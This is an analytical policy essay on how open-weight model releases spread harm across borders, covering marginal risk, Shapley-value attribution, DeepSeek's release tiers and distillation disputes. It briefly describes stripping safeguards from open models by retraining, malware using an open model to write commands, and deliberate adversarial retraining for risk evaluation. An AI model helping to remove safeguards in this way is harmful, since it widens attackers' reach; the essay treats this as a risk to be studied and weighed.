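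The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The new model was still far more capable of attacks than its predecessor, scoring 81% compared with the 33% reported in Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points. The removal reduced that increase by 9.5 points, about a sixth.

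Hacking skills are hard to filter out of training data because they overlap with ordinary programming. Repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require understanding how the program fails. Filtering may work better for biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text on dangerous biology from the training data of small models, then tried to teach it to them. The models resisted up to 10,000 rounds of further training on such material, far more than models with other protections, and the filtering did not reduce their general ability. They could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it in the request.

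Moonshot's scores also show how much a published model can change after its release. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more of the later stages of training. Another developer with enough chips and expertise could train the published Kimi K3 further, without leaving anything out, though few organisations could afford to do this on Moonshot's scale. A test on the day of release measures what the model can do at that time, and people may find ways to get more out of it for as long as copies exist.

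Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That aim allows it to publish a model as dangerous as the best existing one. In December 2026 DeepSeek announced a related policy of requiring separate approval before it publishes the weights of a model it has cleared for hosted use. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, the company will compare each candidate with the strongest model people can already download and with leading closed models. Both companies now treat publication as riskier than hosting, but each still judges its own releases.

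### Armies and intelligence services

The best-known case of military use involves Llama, an American model. On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper in which six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions and helping with intelligence and operational decisions. A second paper, by researchers at a Chinese state aviation company, described using Llama 2 to work out tactics for jamming enemy electronics from aircraft.

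Meta replied that any use by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and broke its rules, which then banned all military use. It also called a single outdated model irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI. One of its research leaders pointed out that the ChatBIT team had used only about 100,000 military dialogues, a tiny amount for a language model. Meta had an obvious reason to play the matter down, but the technical point was reasonable. The reports did not show that any Chinese unit had put ChatBIT into service.

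Three days later Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and it later extended the permission to allied governments. The earlier ban on military use had kept out contractors such as Lockheed Martin, which obey licences, but had not stopped the researchers in China. The new policy reduced that imbalance, but the ban on Chinese military use remained just as hard to enforce.

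The Llama case has lost most of its practical importance because the Chinese military can now use better models from its own country. CNAS judges that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, both from early 2026, could support intelligence analysis and operational planning, though their energy use and slow responses have held back wide deployment. Llama may have saved some Chinese researchers a year or so of waiting. Any lasting benefit to the military was probably experience in adapting language models.

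In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found malicious software in emails to government officials. The software, which the team named LAMEHUG, used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write the commands it would run on an infected computer. It sent its requests to a copy of the model that Hugging Face, an American company, made available online. The team attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence.

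Alibaba could not have stopped this by closing accounts, because the attackers were not its customers. Hugging Face could have blocked them, but they could then have moved to another host or run the model on their own servers. The model probably added little harm, since Russian military hackers have written such commands themselves for years. An open model would make more difference to a state or armed group without such hackers, but there is hardly any public evidence about those users.

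Military use also benefits some countries. When an Australian defence contractor adapts Llama, Australia's government counts that as a benefit and its adversaries as a loss. The two may partly cancel in a total across all countries, unless the model makes war more likely or more destructive.

### Censorship and bias in the weights

An open-weight model keeps some of its developer's political choices wherever it is run. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's leading open model in November 2025, was heavily censored in Chinese. In CAISI's September 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. A Malaysian school that runs such a model for Chinese-speaking pupils may pass on the Chinese government's account of events even if nobody in China sends the school anything.

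Users can correct political bias more easily in an open-weight model than in a hosted one. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions Beijing censors. The same kind of retraining can be misused to remove safeguards. Users can also correct only the faults they know about. CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time, but 27% of the time when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental result of political training, not sabotage. A company that tested R1 only on ordinary programming tasks would not have noticed the increase.

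### When a release helps competitors catch up

Competitors can build on a published model to reach the same level for less money, which may reduce the leading country's lead. Lost sales are mostly a transfer to buyers. The other harms arise if companies and governments respond by cancelling worthwhile research, spending more just to stay ahead, or cutting safety tests short.

A simple calculation shows how a shorter lead can discourage investment. Let F be the cost of developing a model, m the monthly profit while it has no close competitor, and L the length of that lead in months. If profits are negligible once competitors catch up, the company recovers its money only when

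m × L ≥ F

If a leading model in late 2027 costs 2 billion dollars, the middle of Woodward and Rogoyski's range, a company with a ten-month lead needs a profit of 200 million dollars a month to recover that cost. With a four-month lead, it needs 500 million. If the shorter lead makes the company cancel a model that would have been worth more than 2 billion dollars to users, the world is worse off. If the company goes ahead but earns less, its shareholders bear most of the loss.

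Competition can also push spending up. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues found that patenting in British industries rose with competition up to a point and then fell. They argue that closely matched companies innovate to get ahead of one another, while those far behind may give up when the reward shrinks. The months after DeepSeek R1's release look more like the first case. Meta, whose Llama models R1 had outperformed, raised its planned investment for 2025 from $60–65 billion in January to $70–72 billion in October. It might have done so anyway, since all the large American technology companies were building data centres.

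Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open ones. The gap has nearly closed on some tests. Moonshot AI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests AI agents on realistic command-line tasks, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

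Open releases may not be the reason the gap between open and closed models is small. Chinese developers may also have caught up through their own research, or by training on the outputs of American models. The House Homeland Security Committee says that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect such outputs from closed models, which would have been possible even if no weights had been published. To isolate the effect of releases, a researcher would have to compare developers who built on published weights with similar developers who could not. Nobody seems to have done this for leading models.

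Governments have reacted to one another's releases more visibly than companies have. In their first group of recommendations, the House committees call for an American alternative to the Chinese open models. The US government had already called for more American open models in July 2025, six months after R1. If Chinese releases lead the United States to publish models it would otherwise have kept private, some of the benefits and harms of those models are also indirect effects of Chinese policy. Countries outside the race would feel these effects too. They would also bear the risk if developers rushed safety tests to keep up, though no public evidence ties a shortened test to a particular open release.

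### Measured ability and unmeasured harm

A rough formula for the misuse that a release adds is

H = n × (p₁ − p₀) × ℓ

where n is the number of attempted attacks, p₁ the chance that an attempt succeeds with the released model, p₀ the chance without it, and ℓ the average loss from a success. The official tests bear mainly on p₁, and only for artificial targets without defenders. A count of victims, such as the 100,000 exposed records in South Korea, gives some idea of ℓ, although nobody has put a price on those records.

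Nobody knows n, because attackers with their own copies do not report to anyone, and the House committees found even lawful business use hard to track. CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major release, which would provide more data, sooner, on what the models can do. To learn about harm, governments would need investigators to record after each serious attack which model the attacker used, whether it was a downloaded copy, and what it did that the attacker could not have done alone.

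The most important unknown is the difference between p₁ and p₀. DeepSeek's model added almost nothing to the damage if the attacker in South Korea would have broken into the same banks with Grok 4.6, but it accounted for nearly all of the damage if the attacker would have given up without it.

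## What would have happened without the release

A release's marginal contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. This is often smaller than the total harm or good people do with the model, because some attackers, perhaps including the one in South Korea, could have carried out their attacks with another model, and honest users would have found other models too.

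### Counting only what a release adds

Suppose, in an invented case, that people abroad use a newly published model to do 1 unit of harm a month, and that they abandon it after 24 months for something better. They do 24 units of harm with it in all. But a developer in another country may have been about to publish a substitute, a model of similar ability that would have served them equally well. Say there was an 80% chance that the substitute would have appeared four months later, and a 20% chance that it would never have appeared. In the first case the release adds only four months of harm, and in the second it adds all 24. The expected addition is

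0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 24 = 8 units

The general formula is

M = h × [q × t + (1 − q) × T]

where h is the monthly harm, q the chance of a substitute, t the months until it arrives and T the months for which people use the model.

More than half of the 8 units (0.2 × 24 = 4.8) come from the unlikely case in which no substitute appears. A government estimating what a release adds should therefore focus more on whether a foreign rival will publish a substitute at all than on whether the rival needs four months or six.

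The result also depends on the substitute being just as useful to criminals. If they could do only half as much harm with it, the released model would keep adding half a unit a month after the substitute arrived, and the expected addition would double to 16. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that one dangerous model makes a second one harmless only if attackers know about the first, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, and the attacker in South Korea did combine several models. Accidents are different because harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it. A second model that reaches new users adds to that harm even if it is no more capable than the first.

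The same discount applies to benefits. If foreigners gained 2 units a month from the model in the example, its release would add 16 units of benefit, not 48.

### Marginal risk since 2024

Researchers usually call the harmful part of this difference marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) traces the term's use for open models to a policy brief that recommended comparing them with closed models or older technology. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a six-step method. The analyst names the threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of the risk that open models add, asks how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and states the assumptions.

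Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws, since attackers had used automated tools for years and there was no known case of success with an open model. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because people could adapt an open image generator to a particular victim and run it on a phone. Tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 show that the first judgement is now out of date. Under this method, the answer is supposed to change as models and defences do.

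Kapoor and colleagues warned that their method could not settle whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and the downsides of holding the model back. AI companies have nevertheless built marginal risk into their release decisions, often with a rival's model as the baseline. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of those referred to competitors' models in this way. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

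OpenAI made a similar comparison before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that on most biology tests, at least one open model from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba already scored at or near gpt-oss's level, and that this helped OpenAI decide to release the model. They had retrained gpt-oss to be more dangerous but had not done the same with the Chinese models, so the comparison may have overstated what gpt-oss added.

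Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with what is already available. Those that do may use very different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own last model and competitors' models. A developer can therefore report a large marginal risk by comparing a new model with the technology of 2023, or almost none by comparing it with the best model available for download last month.

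### The replacement argument

A government can use marginal contribution to argue against restricting its own developers. In Washington the argument is usually that if American companies stop publishing weights, the world will use Chinese ones. Beijing could say the same about American models. The argument needs four premises:

1. The restriction would stop the country's developers from publishing models they would otherwise have published.
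2. Developers elsewhere can soon build models that are about as good.
3. Those developers will want to publish, and their governments will let them, whatever the first country does.
4. Users, including malicious ones, will move to the foreign models.

If all four conditions hold, the restriction hardly changes what people abroad can do, whether helpful or harmful, and the restricting country loses customers and influence.

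The first premise is the easiest to accept, provided the government enforces its rule. The others depend on facts about rival countries, and the recent history of open models is a partial test of them.

Llama's decline supports the fourth premise. Most programmers had already moved to Qwen when Meta kept Muse Spark private in spring 2026, so they probably lost little. National governments, many of which had built on Llama, were slower to switch.

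The same history is much weaker evidence for the third premise. Meta lost its users to a competitor while it was still free to publish, so no American restriction caused Llama's decline. These events also don't show whether Alibaba would have published Qwen if Meta had never published Llama. Meta's success may have encouraged Alibaba to try the same strategy. If so, an early American restriction might have prevented some of the Chinese releases that were expected to make a restriction pointless.

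### A better excuse for the country that is behind

How quickly a substitute could appear depends on the gap between countries' best open models. In August 2025 the gap between the United States and China was small. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss-120b trailed the company's leading closed model by only 1.2 percentage points on questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and that DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well. If either country had withheld its models that month, someone looking for help with laboratory work could have used the other's.

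By December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues thought Chinese models seemed to have caught up with or even passed the rest of the world's. By autumn 2026, Chinese models led other open models in CAISI's hacking tests and, according to the House committees, in value for money, so the two governments are no longer in the same position. If Washington had stopped American open releases in autumn 2026, anyone who wanted the strongest open model could have kept using a Chinese one. The loss would have been greater among mid-sized models, where gpt-oss-120b was the clear favourite.

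If China had halted open-weight releases, the strongest open models would not have been available. American companies have better closed models and could in principle have published one the next day, but it is doubtful that they would have, because they earn their money from hosted access.

The replacement argument is a much better excuse for the country that is behind than for the one that is ahead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a release adds 1 unit of harm for each month, over 24 months, in which no equally good model would otherwise be available. If there is a 95% chance that an equally good Chinese model is already available when an American company publishes, the American release adds an expected 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 units. If there is only a 30% chance that an American company would release an equivalent within four months when China does not, a Chinese release adds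 an expected 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 24 = 18 units.

A company can argue more easily than a government that similar models would have been available anyway. If DeepSeek withheld a model, users could turn to Moonshot, Zhipu or Alibaba, so DeepSeek can fairly say that its release adds little. The Chinese government can't say this about all four companies' releases together, because it could restrict them all at once. For a national release policy, the relevant substitutes are those that would come from other countries.

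Whether foreign substitutes would appear depends partly on foreign politics. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that government support has played a substantial role in China's open models and is not guaranteed to continue. An American official who argues that restriction is futile because China will always publish open models is therefore relying on a prediction about Chinese government policy.

### What happened after the June directive

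The American directive of June 2026 is an imperfect test, because it restricted hosted models and Commerce soon lifted it. Foreign users, including the French president, started to talk about alternatives, which fits the fourth premise. But no open model matched the ones Anthropic had switched off, so foreigners who needed that capability had to go without it for nineteen days.

By 17 September, about three months after the order, CAISI had tested GLM-5.3, which came close to Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview. A permanent American ban might therefore have kept roughly that level of hacking ability from foreigners for a few months. Zhipu was presumably developing GLM-5.3 anyway, as the second premise predicts.

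Beijing's behaviour fits the third premise less well. Chinese officials were discussing limits on their country's best models in the same month as the directive. The licences they proposed in October would be automatic for open releases, so China was not blocking such releases, but it was not treating an American restriction simply as an opportunity either. Nobody outside the government knows whether the directive influenced the officials, who also had security concerns.

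### How much the argument excuses

The replacement argument is a serious one. If a model is already on thousands of computers abroad, a government that forbids its own company to publish an equal one protects nobody. It also deprives users of a model they would have preferred, perhaps because it works better in their language. Williams and colleagues describe the companies' version of the argument, which is that spending time and money on safeguards seems wasteful if they don't make the world appreciably safer.

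Critics of this reasoning reply that nobody accepts it in other dangerous fields. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The post argues that the laboratory's conduct would not become acceptable if its staff learned that another laboratory was just as careless. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

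Comparing open-weight releases to careless laboratories works only for some releases. Two careless laboratories can cause two pandemics, so the second adds nearly as much risk as the first. A second model with the same hacking ability adds much less risk if every attacker already has the first. The comparison fits accidents, models with different strengths, and models that bring in new users.

The critics have a stronger case when the substitute does not exist yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A government can check whether a model is available for download today, but it can much more easily fool itself about what a rival will publish in four months, especially when the forecast allows what it already wanted to do.

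The LessWrong post originally argued that with only three to ten leading developers, each must account for a sizeable part of the total risk. A reader gave a counterexample, which the post's author accepted. In it, three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI, and whichever is built first has a 90% chance of killing everyone. The risk of extinction is then 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three, so the third adds only 2.9 percentage points. But each of the three can claim to be the third, and the contributions they claim would then add up to only 8.6 points of the 89.3% risk.

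### Two releases on the same day

Suppose that two countries release equally capable models on the same day, and that people use them to do a total of 1 unit of harm a month for 24 months, just as they would have done with one model. If either country had withheld its model, people would have used the other's and done the same 24 units of harm. Each release therefore has a marginal contribution of zero, yet the two together cause all 24 units, because none of the harm would have happened if both governments had withheld their models.

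Each of two governments can correctly calculate that its own release changed nothing, given the other's release. Adding up the two answers leads to the false conclusion that neither release caused anything, so marginal contribution is a flawed way to share out responsibility.

At least one company's rule had this gap. Meta's framework of February 2025, as Williams and colleagues quote it, counted a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". Two equally dangerous models would both pass, because the catastrophe could occur with either one. Courts have faced this problem in asbestos cases. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine, but some courts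 would hold all five operators liable.

Economists have a standard way of dividing a total that several parties produce together. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, proposed it in 1953. Imagine that the parties join one at a time, and record how much each adds to the total when it joins. Do this for every possible order and take the average. For party i among n parties, the Shapley value is

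φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(those before i, together with i) − v(those before i)]

where v is the total that a group would produce by itself and the sum runs over all n! orders.

With two countries there are only two orders. If country A comes first, it adds 24 units and B adds nothing, and if B comes first, the reverse is true. Each country's share is its average, 12 units, and the two shares add up to the 24 units of harm people actually suffered. By the same method, each of the three AI developers in the LessWrong example has a share of 29.8 percentage points, about ten times what it adds as the last to join.

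The method also works for releases at different times. Suppose A publishes a model now, B is certain to publish an equal one in four months, and both models fall out of use 24 months from now. A alone would cause 24 units, B alone 20, and the two together 24.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 24 | 0 |
| B, then A | 4 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 14 | 10 |

A's marginal contribution is 4 units and B's is zero, so 20 of the 24 units are attributed to neither. The Shapley value divides all 24 between them, and gives A more because it published sooner.

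This method also has a weakness, because its answer depends on who counts as a party. Suppose four Chinese companies and one American company publish equal models on the same day. If the parties are countries, each has a share of 12. If the parties are companies, each has 4.8, so the Chinese companies together have 19.2. The country is the natural unit for judging national policies, since a government makes one policy for all its developers. But someone could count companies instead to blame China, or split the American side into Meta, OpenAI, Google and others to excuse it.

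The Shapley value is also the wrong figure for some decisions. If B has already published and A is deciding what to do, A should use its marginal contribution, because holding back won't undo B's release. If neither has published and the governments are still negotiating, the marginal contribution is misleading, since they could agree to prevent all 24 units. The LessWrong post argues that talk of marginal risk treats other people's recklessness as fixed when the obvious remedy is to coordinate. That criticism is fair when governments can talk to each other but choose not to.

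### The most permissive capable country

Without an agreement, one release is enough to make a model available everywhere. The strongest model that anyone in the world can download has an ability of

R = max over all countries i of min(kᵢ, rᵢ)

where kᵢ is the ability of the best model that country i's developers can build and are willing to publish, and rᵢ is the highest ability its government lets them publish.

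Suppose country A can build models up to a capability level of 100 but allows releases only up to 60, country B can reach 90 and allows all releases, and country C also allows all releases but can reach only 50. The strongest model available for download worldwide is then at 90. If A tightened its limit to 40, that level would not change, but if B adopted A's limit of 60, it would fall to 60. C's policy is as loose as B's, but it doesn't affect the strongest model available because C's developers are too far behind. Availability therefore depends on the most permissive of the capable countries, which in autumn 2026 was China.

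The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. All of them mean well, and most think the discovery is too dangerous to publish. The most optimistic member disagrees and mentions it at a conference, which decides the matter for the whole group.

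The chance that a harmful model is released by mistake rises with the number of governments that can allow it. Suppose a release would do more harm than good, and five governments each have an independent 10% chance of judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them allows it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Having more governments able to decide helps when a release would do more good than harm, since only one has to recognise this.

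Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that someone in this position defer to some extent to the group. A government inclined to allow a release that all the other capable governments have held back should ask what they know, and treat their reluctance as evidence that it has misjudged the danger. This would help prevent honest mistakes. It would help less when a government has judged the danger correctly but counts only its own gains, because that government already knows about the harm and may allow the release anyway.

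The curse also limits what the replacement argument can prove. A and C are right that their restrictions would not change the strongest model available, but B's would. If B is wrong about the danger, the caution of the other two will not help anyone.

### DeepSeek's December policy

A 12-page summary published on 3 December 2026 describes DeepSeek's policy of comparing each candidate for release with the strongest open and closed models. The comparison covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek grades each area separately, so a model that is mediocre overall can still face the strictest rules for its hacking ability.

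| Tier | Ability in the area | What publishing the weights requires |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against "red lines", further precautions and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

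The precautions in L2 suit open weights well. DeepSeek must prefer measures that still work after release and consider publishing in stages, according to 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. It must also test every model it plans to publish with its servers' safety filters switched off, as 赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*. The ethics committee has at least seven members, but they come from DeepSeek's own management, legal, product and other teams.

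The policy's status is uncertain. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported that the document was missing from DeepSeek's website on 4 December, although users had saved copies.

DeepSeek's first tier, L1, turns the replacement argument into a company rule. The argument is that a weaker model adds little danger if people can already download a more dangerous one. But the standard rises whenever someone releases a stronger open model. Suppose the strongest open model scores 50 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 70. A DeepSeek model that scores 54 is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. Once DeepSeek publishes it, a model that scores 53 is in L1, although it would have needed approval before. If five developers in turn each publish a model 4 points above the last, the top open score rises from 50 to 70, even though no single release adds more than 4 points.

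Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope and says it is inappropriate to compare a new frontier model with every available model, because some lack sufficient safeguards and can do serious harm. The LessWrong post adds that a developer can pass any test of marginal risk by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace.

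Comparing a new system with what already exists does not always have this effect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A railway that follows this principle stays as safe as it was or becomes safer, because the existing system it is compared with is good. DeepSeek's first tier, by contrast, compares a model with the most capable one already in circulation, and this baseline becomes more capable each year.

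Models in L1 are by definition weaker than the current leader, so they cannot raise the mark. The mark rises when DeepSeek approves a model in L2 or L3, or when another company publishes a stronger one under laxer rules. An American release would loosen DeepSeek's standard as much as a Chinese one would. The upper boundary also rises as closed models improve, so a model in L3 today might drop to L2 within the year.

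The red lines are meant to stop models from becoming steadily more dangerous through a series of small increases. DeepSeek takes them from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which sets five across the four areas. If the lines stay fixed, DeepSeek should refuse to release an L2 model that crosses one, however small its lead over the previous best. But the published tiers require the red-line analysis only from L2 upwards. If another company published a model that crossed a red line, DeepSeek's next model could cross it too and still fall in L1 because it was slightly weaker. DeepSeek says it will not go ahead with any release whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable, which ought to prevent such a release. But *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* notes that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish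 its full analysis of safety margins.

More promisingly, 程 mentions that DeepSeek's staff must record a model's cumulative contribution to each risk as well as its marginal one. In the example above, the fifth developer would have to record the 20-point rise since the count began alongside its own 4 points. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends something similar, because each model may look safe next to its predecessors while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. It says developers should state whether they are comparing a model with the world before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available, and should prepare to reduce the total risk.

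A fixed baseline would be a poor rule for single releases, because it could block a model that adds nothing to what people can already download. It works much better for tracking the combined change from all releases. DeepSeek can record that change but can't do much about it alone, since other companies will keep publishing models. China's Ministry of Commerce, which now registers the largest Chinese models before export, could track the change from Chinese releases and act on it. No government or international body appears to track it worldwide.

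## When a released model rests on another country's work

In January 2025 DeepSeek posted R1-Distill-Llama-70B on Hugging Face. Meta had trained the original weights in the United States and released them as Llama 3.3. DeepSeek then trained them further on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions generated by its own R1 model. If fraudsters in Brazil use the resulting model, they are relying on both an American release and a Chinese one.

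When two countries release equally capable models on the same day, criminals need only one of them. But a model that one country adapts from another's base model depends on the work of both. Many large models depend on foreign work in a similar way, because developers take weights, methods, chips and other models' outputs from wherever they can get them.

### Weights to start from

Chinese developers relied on Meta first. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, many Chinese laboratories built their own models on Meta's Llama and its architecture (the layout of a model's calculations) after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. A developer can also borrow the architecture without the weights. In November 2023, programmers noticed that Yi-34B, from the Beijing start-up 01.AI, had Llama's architecture with two components renamed. 01.AI had trained its own weights, so using Llama's architecture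 saved it some design work but not the cost of training.

American companies now build on Chinese models too. In July 2025 Nvidia released OpenReasoning-Nemotron, a family of models it built from Qwen2.5 weights and trained on solutions generated by DeepSeek's R1. In March 2026 Anysphere acknowledged that Composer 2, a new model for its coding tool Cursor, started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. An Anysphere employee said that about a quarter of the computing used to make the finished model had gone into the base. Without Kimi, Anysphere would have had to find another base or pay for one, so that share isn't an exact measure of Moonshot's contribution.

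Companies sometimes deny that their model derives from another. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper alleging that a version of Huawei's Pangu Pro model had copied elements of Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei's research laboratory replied the next day that it had developed and trained the model independently (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). Because both companies are Chinese, the answer doesn't change China's share of the model's effects, but it would if one of the companies were American.

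### Published methods

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Many recent ones also use a mixture of experts, which runs only a fraction of the model's parameters for each word. The French company Mistral had already used this design when DeepSeek published a particularly effective version in December 2024. Meinhardt and colleagues explain that Chinese developers valued its efficiency because American export controls limited their supply of chips.

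DeepSeek also published its method for training R1, which rewards the model for reaching correct answers. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* thought almost all work of this kind on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

Published methods are a poor basis for dividing responsibility between countries. If Google's transformer paper made the United States partly responsible for harm from every model built on that design, the country would be partly responsible for almost any harm done with a language model. Other researchers would probably have found a similar design within a few years anyway. It makes more sense to treat old, widely known methods as background and to count only inputs that a supplier could still have withheld.

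### The answers of closed models

The provider of a closed model can, at least in principle, withhold the model's answers. Companies routinely distil their own models, using one model's answers to train a smaller, cheaper one. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' outputs to build competing models, as Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025) noted when OpenAI first raised the matter publicly.

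The accusations became much more specific in 2026. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier*, 2026).

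On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, they alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. Anthropic said that Alibaba had used Claude's answers to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

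Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had secretly sent some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as Kimi's, almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. Such rerouting could affect only users of Moonshot's hosted service.

Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, which consists of account and traffic records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The public case is weaker for the claim about Fable and Kimi K3, which depends largely on the government's word because Anthropic's September account of Moonshot mainly concerns Anthropic's Opus models.

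It is even harder to tell how much the answers contributed. The three agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike quoted by Just Security, called it only part of the reason for their rapid progress. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they totaled about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of the text that DeepSeek used to train V3. But a small amount of good material can improve a model substantially, as DeepSeek showed when it turned Llama into a reasoning model with 800,000 examples. Anthropic's own experiments suggest the same. They also suggest that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous skills in hacking or biology even when the answers contain little about either subject.

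Some borrowing is accidental. In a statement reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

### How the companies and Beijing replied

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the agencies' advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms and lists the US*. In response to the earlier suspicion about R1, DeepSeek had told the referees of its paper that the model did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

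Beijing has been more forthcoming. On 27 July, a Chinese Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said that the accusations against Moonshot lacked evidence and legal backing (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). The spokesperson also pointed to how soon Chinese models had followed American ones, and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In response to the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

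The argument from timing is weak because a developer can distil late in training. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Beijing is right that American companies distil Chinese models, as Nvidia did with R1, but DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows this. The White House makes roughly the same distinction between permitted and unpermitted distillation. In July Kratsios defended legitimate distillation and condemned the "large-scale, covert" kind. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), this distinction could let Washington punish particular companies without restricting open models in general.

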